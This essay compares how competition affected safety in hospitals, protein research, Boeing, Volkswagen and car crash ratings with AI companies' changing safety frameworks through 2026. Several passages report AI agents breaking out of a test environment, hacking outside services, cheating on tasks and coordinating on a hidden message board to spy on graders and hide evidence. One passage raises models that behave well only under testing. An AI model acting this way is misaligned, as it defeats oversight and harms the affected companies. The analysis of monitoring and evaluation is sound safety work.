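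Propper, Burgess and Gossage reported in *Competition and quality* (2008) that competition between hospitals had shortened waiting times, but that heart-attack patients were more likely to die in hospitals that faced more competition. They concluded that hospitals had cut the kinds of quality that buyers could not see.

An earlier version of the study, *Competition and Quality* (2003), found that the gap in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was widest around 1995, when competition was at its height. The government played competition down from 1996 and discouraged it after 1997. This timing makes it less likely that hospitals in competitive areas were simply worse all along. Over the whole period, the deaths linked to competition outnumbered the lives saved by better medical technology. The researchers added that hospitals might have improved other services enough to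 raise quality overall, since heart attacks are only a small part of what hospitals treat.

### Hospitals that competed at fixed prices

From January 2006, family doctors had to offer patients a choice of several hospitals for planned treatment. The government now set a fixed price for each procedure, so a hospital could not attract patients by being cheaper. It also gave patients information on waiting times and, later, on death rates. Hospitals that attracted more patients received more money.

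*Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) followed more than 400,000 heart-attack patients from 2002 to 2008. Before the reform, death rates were falling at about the same pace in areas with many hospitals and areas with few. Afterwards they fell faster where hospitals had more competition, by 0.31 percentage points a year in an area one standard deviation more competitive than average. About 14% of patients died within 30 days at the time. The researchers estimated that the reform prevented about 300 deaths a year among some 70,000 heart-attack patients.

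*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared hospitals before and after the reform and found a similar effect. When a hospital's market became 10% less concentrated, its heart-attack death rate fell by about 2.5%, or a third of a percentage point. Patients also spent less time in hospital, and spending did not rise. The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) reports that, in the version published in 2013, heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least.

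In *Competition, Incentives and the English NHS*, Propper attributed the contrast between the two reforms to differences in prices and information. In the 1990s, hospitals competed on what buyers could measure, mainly waiting times. After 2006, doctors could steer patients towards better hospitals without having to weigh quality against price.

This explains the 1990s better than it explains the later success. Heart attacks are emergencies, so the patients in these studies did not choose their hospital in either period. If competition saved them after 2006, hospitals competing for patients who needed planned operations must have improved their emergency care too. Better management is one possible reason. Propper cites evidence that competition improved hospital management, and Cooper and colleagues report that a one-standard-deviation improvement in management was associated with a heart-attack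 death rate 0.66 points lower.

If the same thing happened in AI, safety work that customers could see might also reduce dangers they could not see. A company that kept careful records and investigated faults would probably be safer in both respects. But a hospital uses many of the same staff, scanners and routines for planned and emergency patients, while it is much less clear that making a coding assistant reliable also makes it harder for a future system to escape human control.

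### How strong the hospital evidence is

The British prime minister used the research by Cooper and colleagues to defend further competition in the NHS. Critics then argued in the medical journal *The Lancet* that the research did not show that patient choice had caused death rates to fall, as reported in Queen Mary University of London's *Government claim that patient choice improves healthcare is based on flawed research*. Critics added on a London School of Economics blog that heart-attack deaths reflect people's access to heart specialists more than hospital quality. Someone who lives near a hospital may survive simply because the ambulance arrives sooner.

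A new treatment that reached areas with many hospitals first could explain why death rates began to fall faster after 2006. Living near a hospital cannot by itself explain the change, since the hospitals were already there. Cooper and colleagues checked for some explanations of the first kind. Being in a city had no clear effect, and neither did competition between local schools, which should have mattered if the reform's apparent benefits came from dense populations.

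Supporters of the research replied on another LSE blog that the critics had no theory of how competition at fixed prices could harm patients, but economists do have one. A hospital gains from attracting another patient only if the fixed price is higher than the cost of treating them. If the price is lower, the hospital loses money on each extra patient and has a reason to let quality fall. *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe*, a review of European studies, describes research which found that after the reform in England, the quality of hip and knee replacements declined at hospitals with more competition. The researchers blamed prices that made these operations unprofitable.

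The heart-attack result has also become less certain. Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, used data up to 2010 and distinguished between types of heart attack, some much more dangerous than others. They found no statistically significant overall effect on deaths from heart attacks or strokes. Deaths after hip fractures fell by about 0.6 percentage points from an average of 3.5%, but the true effect could plausibly have been close to zero.

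A wider overview, *Competition among health care providers*, reports that competition has tended to improve quality where a regulator sets prices. Where hospitals set their own prices, roughly equal numbers of studies have found good effects, bad effects and no effect. One limitation, according to the overview, is that almost all of this research measures quality by death rates. Fixed prices therefore look better than negotiated ones, but the evidence is too weak to be sure that they will save lives.

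AI companies compete in conditions closer to those of the 1990s market. They set their own prices, and their customers can judge speed and usefulness much more easily than the risk of catastrophe.

### Scientists racing to publish

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied a race in which quality is unusually easy to measure. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which can help other scientists design drugs. They add their results to a public database, the Protein Data Bank, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit.

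In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein measured speed by how long a team took from collecting its data to submitting the finished protein structure. They measured quality by how much fine detail the structure showed, how well it matched data the team had set aside for checking, and how many physically unlikely angles it contained. They also estimated how important each protein had seemed before anyone solved its structure.

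The most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and teams mapped their structures faster but less well. Important proteins might simply be harder to map, so the economists also looked at large publicly funded projects whose scientists had less to gain from publishing first. The link between a protein's promise and poor quality was much weaker in those projects, which suggests that the race itself caused much of the problem.

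These scientists were careful professionals whose colleagues could inspect their results, yet they hurried for a prize far smaller than world domination. In a separate study, Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to publication usually still published their work and received about a fifth fewer citations than the winners. But a poor protein structure seldom does lasting harm, because another team can produce a better one later.

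### Boeing and Volkswagen

Boeing had strong reasons to build safe aircraft, including strict regulators and the certainty that a crash would be widely reported. In 2011 its rival Airbus was winning large orders for a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and American Airlines, a long-standing Boeing customer, was about to buy it. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but decided to put larger engines on its existing 737, which would take less time.

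The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing left this software, which relied on a single sensor, out of the pilots' manuals. Airlines wanted to avoid the cost of retraining pilots, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed time in a simulator. Two of the new 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators for the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule.

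The airlines' wishes made this worse, because they pay for the plane and the training while their passengers and crew take the risk. Regulators did not prevent the mistake either, partly because they had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety assessment. The disaster cost Boeing more than $20 billion, which shows that even an enormous loss does little to deter managers who do not expect it. But the disaster was an exception in an industry that has become very safe, largely because investigators study accidents and every airline and manufacturer must act on the lessons.

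Boeing's managers may have believed that the plane was safe, but Volkswagen set out to deceive its regulators. It wanted to sell cheap, economical diesel cars, but struggled to meet American pollution limits without making the cars more expensive or less pleasant to use. So it installed software that turned the pollution controls fully on only when it recognised a laboratory test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage people's lungs. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

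Buyers had little reason to complain, because their cars drove well and other people breathed most of the fumes. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring the cars' emissions while driving them on ordinary roads. The scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion. Later tests showed that many other manufacturers' diesels also polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, though not always because of illegal software.

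These two companies show that fines, lawsuits and a famous brand can fail to stop a company from cutting corners when the danger is hard to see. People remember them because they went so badly wrong, so they do not show that competition usually makes businesses careless. A developer could cause a problem like Volkswagen's without intending to, if its model learned to behave well only during tests.

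### Cars that competed on crash ratings

Competition has also made cars much better at protecting the people inside them. In 1997 a European organisation called Euro NCAP began crashing new cars and publishing the results as star ratings. Manufacturers complained that the tests were so severe that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants, but Volvo earned four within months. The Rover 100, a small British car with an old design, received one star, and Rover soon stopped making it.

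The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by car insurers, found that drivers of cars with its top rating in a common type of frontal crash test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with its lowest rating. This does not prove that publishing the ratings made cars safer, because laws and technology were improving at the same time.

A later test gives better evidence that manufacturers respond to ratings. In 2012 the institute began testing crashes in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle. Manufacturers strengthened their cars, and many soon earned the top rating. In 2016 the institute ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that protected the driver well. Only one would have earned the top rating. Some manufacturers had improved the tested side and neglected the other. The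 institute then began rating the passenger's side too, and protection there improved.

Pedestrians had a similar problem because they do not choose the car that hits them. Euro NCAP published separate pedestrian scores from the beginning, and for years most cars did badly. In 2009 it added pedestrian protection to each car's overall star rating, so a manufacturer that wanted five stars now had to protect pedestrians as well. European law was also becoming stricter. This is an encouraging precedent for AI because a rating that customers already cared about could cover dangers to people who never use the product.

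### Why the results differ

Competition improved safety most clearly when an independent organisation measured it and buyers wanted a good result for their own sake. Carmakers could then charge more for safer cars or sell more of them. The hospital reforms suggest another condition, that companies can't win customers by cutting hidden quality to lower their prices. Hip and knee replacements suggest that customers must also be profitable to serve, or companies will have no reason to attract them.

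A rating system could meet these conditions for some AI dangers. Outside testers can repeatedly try to get help with a biological weapon from different companies' models and publish how often they succeed. Business customers might care about the result because it is also evidence of how well the company controls its products. But carmakers improved the side of the car that the institute tested, and AI developers would probably improve their models' responses to the requests that testers used. The testers would have to keep changing those requests.

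Faults that a model shows only once it has real power would be much harder to rate. A crash-test institute can wreck a car to see how it performs, and testers needed only ordinary equipment to detect Volkswagen's excess emissions on the road, but no tester can safely put an AI system in charge of a country.

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so there are no death rates for comparing careful developers with careless ones. Even with plenty of data, death rates can be hard to interpret. English hospitals treat about 70,000 heart attacks a year, and economists with nearly a decade of records still disagree about whether competition reduced the deaths.

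AI developers also replace their best models sooner than carmakers replace their designs. A carmaker sells the same basic design for several years, so a bad rating can reduce its sales while there is still time to fix the car. If an AI model's rating took a year to prepare, customers would already have moved to the next model. Quick tests would solve that problem, but they would miss faults that appear only after long use.

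The hardest difference to overcome may be that an AI developer can hope for a permanent lead over its rivals. A developer with that hope may be willing to lose customers over a bad safety rating. Volvo could not use a better crash rating to take over the car industry permanently, and a hospital that treated more patients could not stop other hospitals from catching up.

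## How AI companies' safety commitments changed under competition, 2023 to August 2026

Since 2023, AI developers have published promises about how they will handle dangerous models. They have no crash-test record, so the most direct way to see how competition has affected them is to compare those promises with later versions and with the companies' actions. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, so it shows more about what they promised than about what they did.

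### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). By October 2025, thirteen organisations had one, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). The table shows when some of the largest developers first published theirs.

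| Company | First framework | Months after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Meta, Microsoft and Amazon | February 2025 | 17 |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, fuller version in August 2025 | 17 and 23 |

Anthropic's example probably explains some of the early dates, since no law required OpenAI to publish anything in 2023. There is also direct evidence that rivals borrowed from one another. In footnotes, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares two of the company's new safety reports to Anthropic's and credits Meta with some of the criteria OpenAI uses to choose which dangers to track. Companies have little reason to credit rivals falsely. OpenAI took up Meta's ideas within two months, so a company that starts late can still influence the leaders.

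A promise to governments explains the timing of the later frameworks better than Anthropic's example does. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the major American AI companies promised world leaders that they would maintain and follow safety frameworks, and publish them by February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs that month, and xAI released a draft that was mostly placeholders. Anthropic's example is unlikely to have led four companies to act in the same month, 17 months after Anthropic published its own framework. But there was no penalty for breaking the Seoul promise, and xAI finished its framework six months after the deadline.

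The influence of competitors' example is hard to separate completely from that of the deadline. Governments took the idea of frameworks from the companies and from METR, and Google DeepMind published its framework only days before the summit. The first few frameworks and much of their content seem to have come from companies following competitors, while the deadline led companies that had been slow to copy them to adopt their own.

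California, New York and the European Union have since required safety frameworks by law, and the leading companies responded by writing additional documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets the Californian and European requirements, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them. Anthropic had already written a separate compliance framework for California. The Midas Project calls this framework much thinner than the company's voluntary policy because it defines risk levels without tying them to binding protections.

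California's law requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, so detailed promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A shared rule therefore does little to stop a race to the bottom if each company decides what the rule requires of it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

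A company that limits itself has to decide what to do if a rival ignores the same danger. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it might loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, but only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it widened the exception, saying it might lower its protections if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then also press the US government for regulation.

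Other companies soon added their own clauses about competitors. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted them. That month, Meta defined its most serious threshold by what a model would "uniquely enable", so a danger that rival models already posed might not count. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

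All four companies had these clauses within six months of Anthropic's wider exception. Frameworks had taken 17 months to spread as widely, though amending a framework is quicker than writing one. The companies may have copied one another, or the same competitive pressure may have affected them all. Not every change loosened the rules, as Google DeepMind removed its broadest wording in September 2025.

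OpenAI's reason was that a careless rival would raise the danger for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. To use the clause, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that the rival had released such a system, announce any change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause anyway.

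Staying ahead of the worst company is a weak condition. Suppose 1,000 people a year ask each of two companies' models for help with a poison. One company blocks 99% of them and the other blocks 90%, so 10 + 100 = 110 people get help. If the first company relaxes its filter to 91%, it still blocks more than the other, but 90 + 100 = 190 people now get help. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should forbid this, if OpenAI can measure the increase. Relaxing the filter would be harmless only if the people it had stopped would have got help from the other company anyway.

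Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can measure it. Developers struggle to assess their own models, and they know less about a rival's models, which may have secret protections. A company could therefore lower its safeguards in response to a danger it had overestimated. Several companies might also lower their safeguards at once after a single defection, or each might accept small increases in risk that add up. The researchers find it hard to imagine an aviation regulator letting a company take fewer precautions because a competitor had killed more people.

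### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic's earlier policies implied that it would stop developing a model if it could not keep the risk acceptably low. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, makes delay depend on the state of the competition. The table shows what the company promised for models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

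| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every close competitor has strong protections | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A close competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The first promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic would use its lead for safety, as the leader does in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. In its second promise, Anthropic resembles a stag hunt player who will be careful if everyone else is. But Anthropic promises least in a close race against a careless rival, where the pressure to cut safety is usually greatest. The second promise also applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence of its competitors' precautions, so a secretive rival could have the same effect as a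 careless one.

Anthropic defended the change by arguing that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead, though it admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen". In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise because of competition it expected, before it had to choose between pausing and keeping up.

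In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors paying for huge training runs would not tolerate limits on their returns. After the revision, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

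Williams and Freund were less troubled, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. The exception for careless rivals had already made the old promise conditional, although Anthropic let people believe it was binding. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it would not keep. They also identified an important change in what Anthropic promises by default, which used to be strong protections that it could lower if rivals did less and is now weaker protections that it will raise if rivals do more or it has a clear lead.

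The change mostly affected Anthropic's written commitments rather than its practices. The company kept its existing protections, including its filters against biological weapons. It weakened its plans for the future by turning its own commitment to protect against theft by state hackers into a recommendation for the whole industry. It also added a rule that its board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the risk report if Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model largely because rivals' models are dangerous too.

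Six weeks later, Anthropic was more careful than its February policy required. The policy no longer mentioned cyber operations. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Anthropic still gave its powerful new model Mythos only to a few trusted organisations because the model could expose security flaws. This counts against the idea that weaker promises always lead to weaker conduct, but it means the public has to rely on the company's judgement. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

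The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind endorsed the option of a joint pause in January, and OpenAI had done so by July, but none of the three companies offered to pause first.

### The Pentagon dispute

Around the time of the revision, Anthropic lost a Defense Department contract because it refused to allow autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department also labelled the company a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that might endanger national security. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours.

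OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns. Axios reported that critics replied that OpenAI's agreement allowed a wide range of military uses, including surveillance of American citizens. Outsiders cannot settle this from OpenAI's general assurance, because they would need to know what the contract forbids, who decides whether a use breaks it, and whether OpenAI can see what the military does with its models.

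Anthropic's own limits raise the same problem. According to the Future of Life Institute, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision. If a company cannot see how a customer uses its model, it has little chance of enforcing a limit on that use.

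The dispute shows how quickly a rival can replace a company that refuses a customer. If Anthropic's example had influenced rivals as Amodei hopes, OpenAI would have refused the same uses and the department would have had fewer alternatives. OpenAI may have insisted on some of the same limits, so the example may have had some effect. But the dispute was mainly about how customers use a finished model, and a company willing to lose a contract over that might still be unwilling to delay its next model.

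Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, but reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Competition for government contracts is one possible reason, though a company might also have decided that its country needed the technology.

### Less testing and disputed launches

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which it released in 2023. OpenAI said it needed automated tests to keep up with more frequent model releases, with slower expert studies to check those tests. Shorter reviews are not always worse, since automation might cut a test from weeks to hours, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the time saved came from doing less testing.

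The revision also removed persuasion, such as a model's ability to manipulate voters, from the dangers the framework required OpenAI to test for, because OpenAI did not think persuasion met its definition of severe harm. The company said it would handle the problem through its rules for users and its investigations of misuse.

The Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies follow their safety policies, describes several launches at which a company seemed to stretch or ignore its own rules:

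- **OpenAI.** In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach its "High" level of danger for cyberattacks. The safety report admitted that the protections against the model acting on its own might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI argued that the framework was ambiguous and required those protections only if the model could also work alone for long periods, which it had no robust way to test.
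- **Google.** In the same month it released an upgrade to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said that the earlier model's safety evaluations still applied. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with new safety documents, which suggested that the upgrade had been running on the newer model all along.
- **xAI.** In August 2025 it promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said that the limit did not apply to coding models.

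xAI's case is the clearest, because the company set a number and then exceeded it. OpenAI's argument has some basis in its framework, which mentions long periods of independent work when it describes the danger. But the framework's list of required protections does not include that condition. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. In Google's case, the company said it had carried out additional evaluations that confirmed the upgrade was safe, but outsiders had only its word for this.

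These cases show that companies sometimes put a launch ahead of their own rules, but not how often. A fair count would include the launches where companies followed their rules, which a watchdog has less reason to publicise. The cases also do not prove that competition was the cause.

### How outsiders grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index partly to counter competitive pressure. It hopes that companies will improve if everyone can compare their safety practices, as carmakers did when Euro NCAP published crash ratings. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts considered 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available by 3 June. They graded companies against fixed standards, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall grades and those for the two areas most relevant to catastrophe. "Existential safety" covers companies'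 plans and research for keeping very advanced AI under control.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
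| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

Only one of the eight companies graded both times improved, and four got worse. This counts against the view that competition raises standards, though six months is a short time and the grading changed slightly. The institute added a reviewer and two indicators, one on military use. OpenAI missed a C+ by only 0.02 points, so its lower grade means little.

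The low grades for existential safety matter more because even the leading companies received them. Reviewers called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate" and objected that detecting a dangerous model does not prevent it from doing harm. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that several reviewers are prominent people who worry about advanced AI, and that the institute has long campaigned for strong action. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safety controls.

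The index also measures safety much less directly than a crash test does. The experts rely mainly on what companies disclose, and a company can improve its disclosures without making its models safer. The experts cannot see, for example, how well a company protects its models from theft. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's questionnaire, and xAI, for the first time, did not. Max Tegmark told Axios that the questionnaire was already influencing discussions inside companies. If he is right, it creates the kind of pressure a race to the top needs, but so far that pressure seems to work best on companies that already care about their reputation for safety.

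### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

The best evidence that a company will slow down in a close race comes from OpenAI, after an accident in July 2026. Its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI's staff later said its AI agents had worked together for months by leaving notes on a message board that nobody at the company knew about.

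On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, might have reached the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It confirmed this in September in *Path to Astra* (2026). For a Critical model, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI drew up stricter security controls and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. This may have complied with the framework, but OpenAI decided for itself which safeguards were adequate.

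OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, though smaller ones continued. OpenAI had also extended its monitoring, which now required extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used to produce their answers.

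*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused part of its development for safety reasons. The pause is some evidence against the view that no company will slow down while its rivals are close, since OpenAI had already lost its lead in revenue to Anthropic. It also somewhat supports Robin Hanson's argument that developers will learn from near misses. But OpenAI did not notice for months that its agents were cooperating, and the warning came only after the agents had broken into other companies' systems.

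Outsiders could check little of this. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had voluntarily reported its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), but OpenAI is the only source for the length of the pause, the work that stopped and the cost of the new monitoring. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the hack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, at most a few hours of OpenAI's revenue. The delay to its research may have cost far more, but no outside estimate exists. OpenAI had also not yet published a full technical account of the hack, so Forlini concluded that it was difficult to say whether the new protections were adequate.

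OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework as its models reached the most serious thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In 2025 it had expected to update the rules before any model became that dangerous, but it was still working out how to handle a Critical model when it already appeared to have one. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that companies and countries needed to start building tools to coordinate slowdowns.

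## What happened when the leading companies called for a slowdown in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, the heads of four competing AI companies agreed within nine hours that development should slow down. They made their promises in public on a known date, so their conduct over the next three months is a test of whether competitors can choose safety over speed. The test is imperfect because most of the promises were vague and outsiders could check few of them.

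### What prompted the call

OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August, after its AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. Its researchers had accidentally given more than 1,000 agents impossible tasks. The agents found a way to cheat, then wrongly inferred that the grading system would fail them for it. They used a hidden message board to share ways of spying on the grading system and hiding the evidence, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

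The agents also broke into a group of OpenAI's own computers and exposed some of its internal data to the public internet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei runs Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, but he added that similar, less severe incidents had happened there too.

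Outsiders still know only part of what happened. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them six days in its offices and showed them only some of the agents' activity from a single week. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thought the break-in at OpenAI itself was probably more important than anything OpenAI let them study.

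Amodei's other reason for alarm was AI's growing role in building AI. He wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said on 6 September that he strongly expected the current pace to continue into recursive self-improvement, though OpenAI said AI was not yet improving itself without human help.

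Then Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control", as Business Standard reported. Another Anthropic employee, Jon Benton, had recently left and accused AI companies of spending too little on safety. Coxon's warning spread widely less than two months before congressional elections. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that members of Congress wanted to act quickly, and that restraint might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The companies therefore had a political reason as well as a safety reason to call for a slowdown.

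### Amodei's three steps

Amodei called his plan "pacing the frontier". Companies would keep training models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to show researchers how a dangerous one might behave. Current models could, and he believed that an extra year or two of alignment research would greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

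1. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, while recognising that it would be hard to check whether anyone was complying.

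Amodei ranked possible agreements for the third step by difficulty. Banning a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement would be harder still. A general slowdown or pause would be hardest.

### What his rivals endorsed

Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. An hour and a half later, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to control the pace of frontier development. That evening Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details needed work. The table separates what each company offered to do alone from what it wanted the industry or governments to do.

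| Company | Offered to do alone | Wanted others to join in |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Admit evaluators | Common standards and limits on speed |
| OpenAI | Admit evaluators and postpone its share sale | Federal safety standards |
| Musk's xAI | Nothing specific | Competitors reviewing one another's models before release |
| Google DeepMind | Nothing specific | A standards body that tests models and might later coordinate a slowdown |

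None of the companies promised that day to slow down on its own by a stated amount. Altman came closest, saying that progress should be slower than it could be and that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law before working on safety. But nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone, so it would be almost impossible to prove that he had broken his promise.

OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, a step that slows a company far less than delaying a model does. Evaluators could still be valuable if the race resembles a stag hunt, and Amodei presented them as the main way to verify any later agreement on speed.

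### What stood in the way

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, so Amodei wanted the US government to give frontier developers waivers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies in one country would then write the rules for everyone, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

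The law does not stop a company from slowing down on its own. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to do so. If they waited for the government, he wrote, people would know that they were seeking rules to suit themselves or playing election politics.

Trump rejected the slowdown because he thought the winner of the AI race would win everything. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, reported that China's leadership dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook", and that the newspaper *Global Times* accused him of trying to exclude China from global AI governance. Amodei's plan made China's response likely, because it combined talks with China with export controls meant to keep China behind. He also conceded that American companies could not safely slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones. Still, the White House later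 took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors usually want rapid growth. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The decision was a sacrifice if the sale would otherwise have gone ahead. But by the end of September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who would also expect a return.

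### The White House Accord

Trump's alternative to a slowdown was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and six companies signed on 29 September. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and the company's president, Greg Brockman, for OpenAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of controls:

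1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including any unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the steps into law later might make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Infosecurity Magazine pointed out that it creates no new regulatory requirements. It contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method.

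The accord extended the promise of outside assessment to Meta and xAI, which had been slower than Anthropic and OpenAI to adopt safety frameworks. But the auditor only has to check whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so a filter designed to stop only the crudest requests for help with a weapon could pass. The accord would do more to prevent a race to the bottom if auditors also had to judge whether the controls were strong enough.

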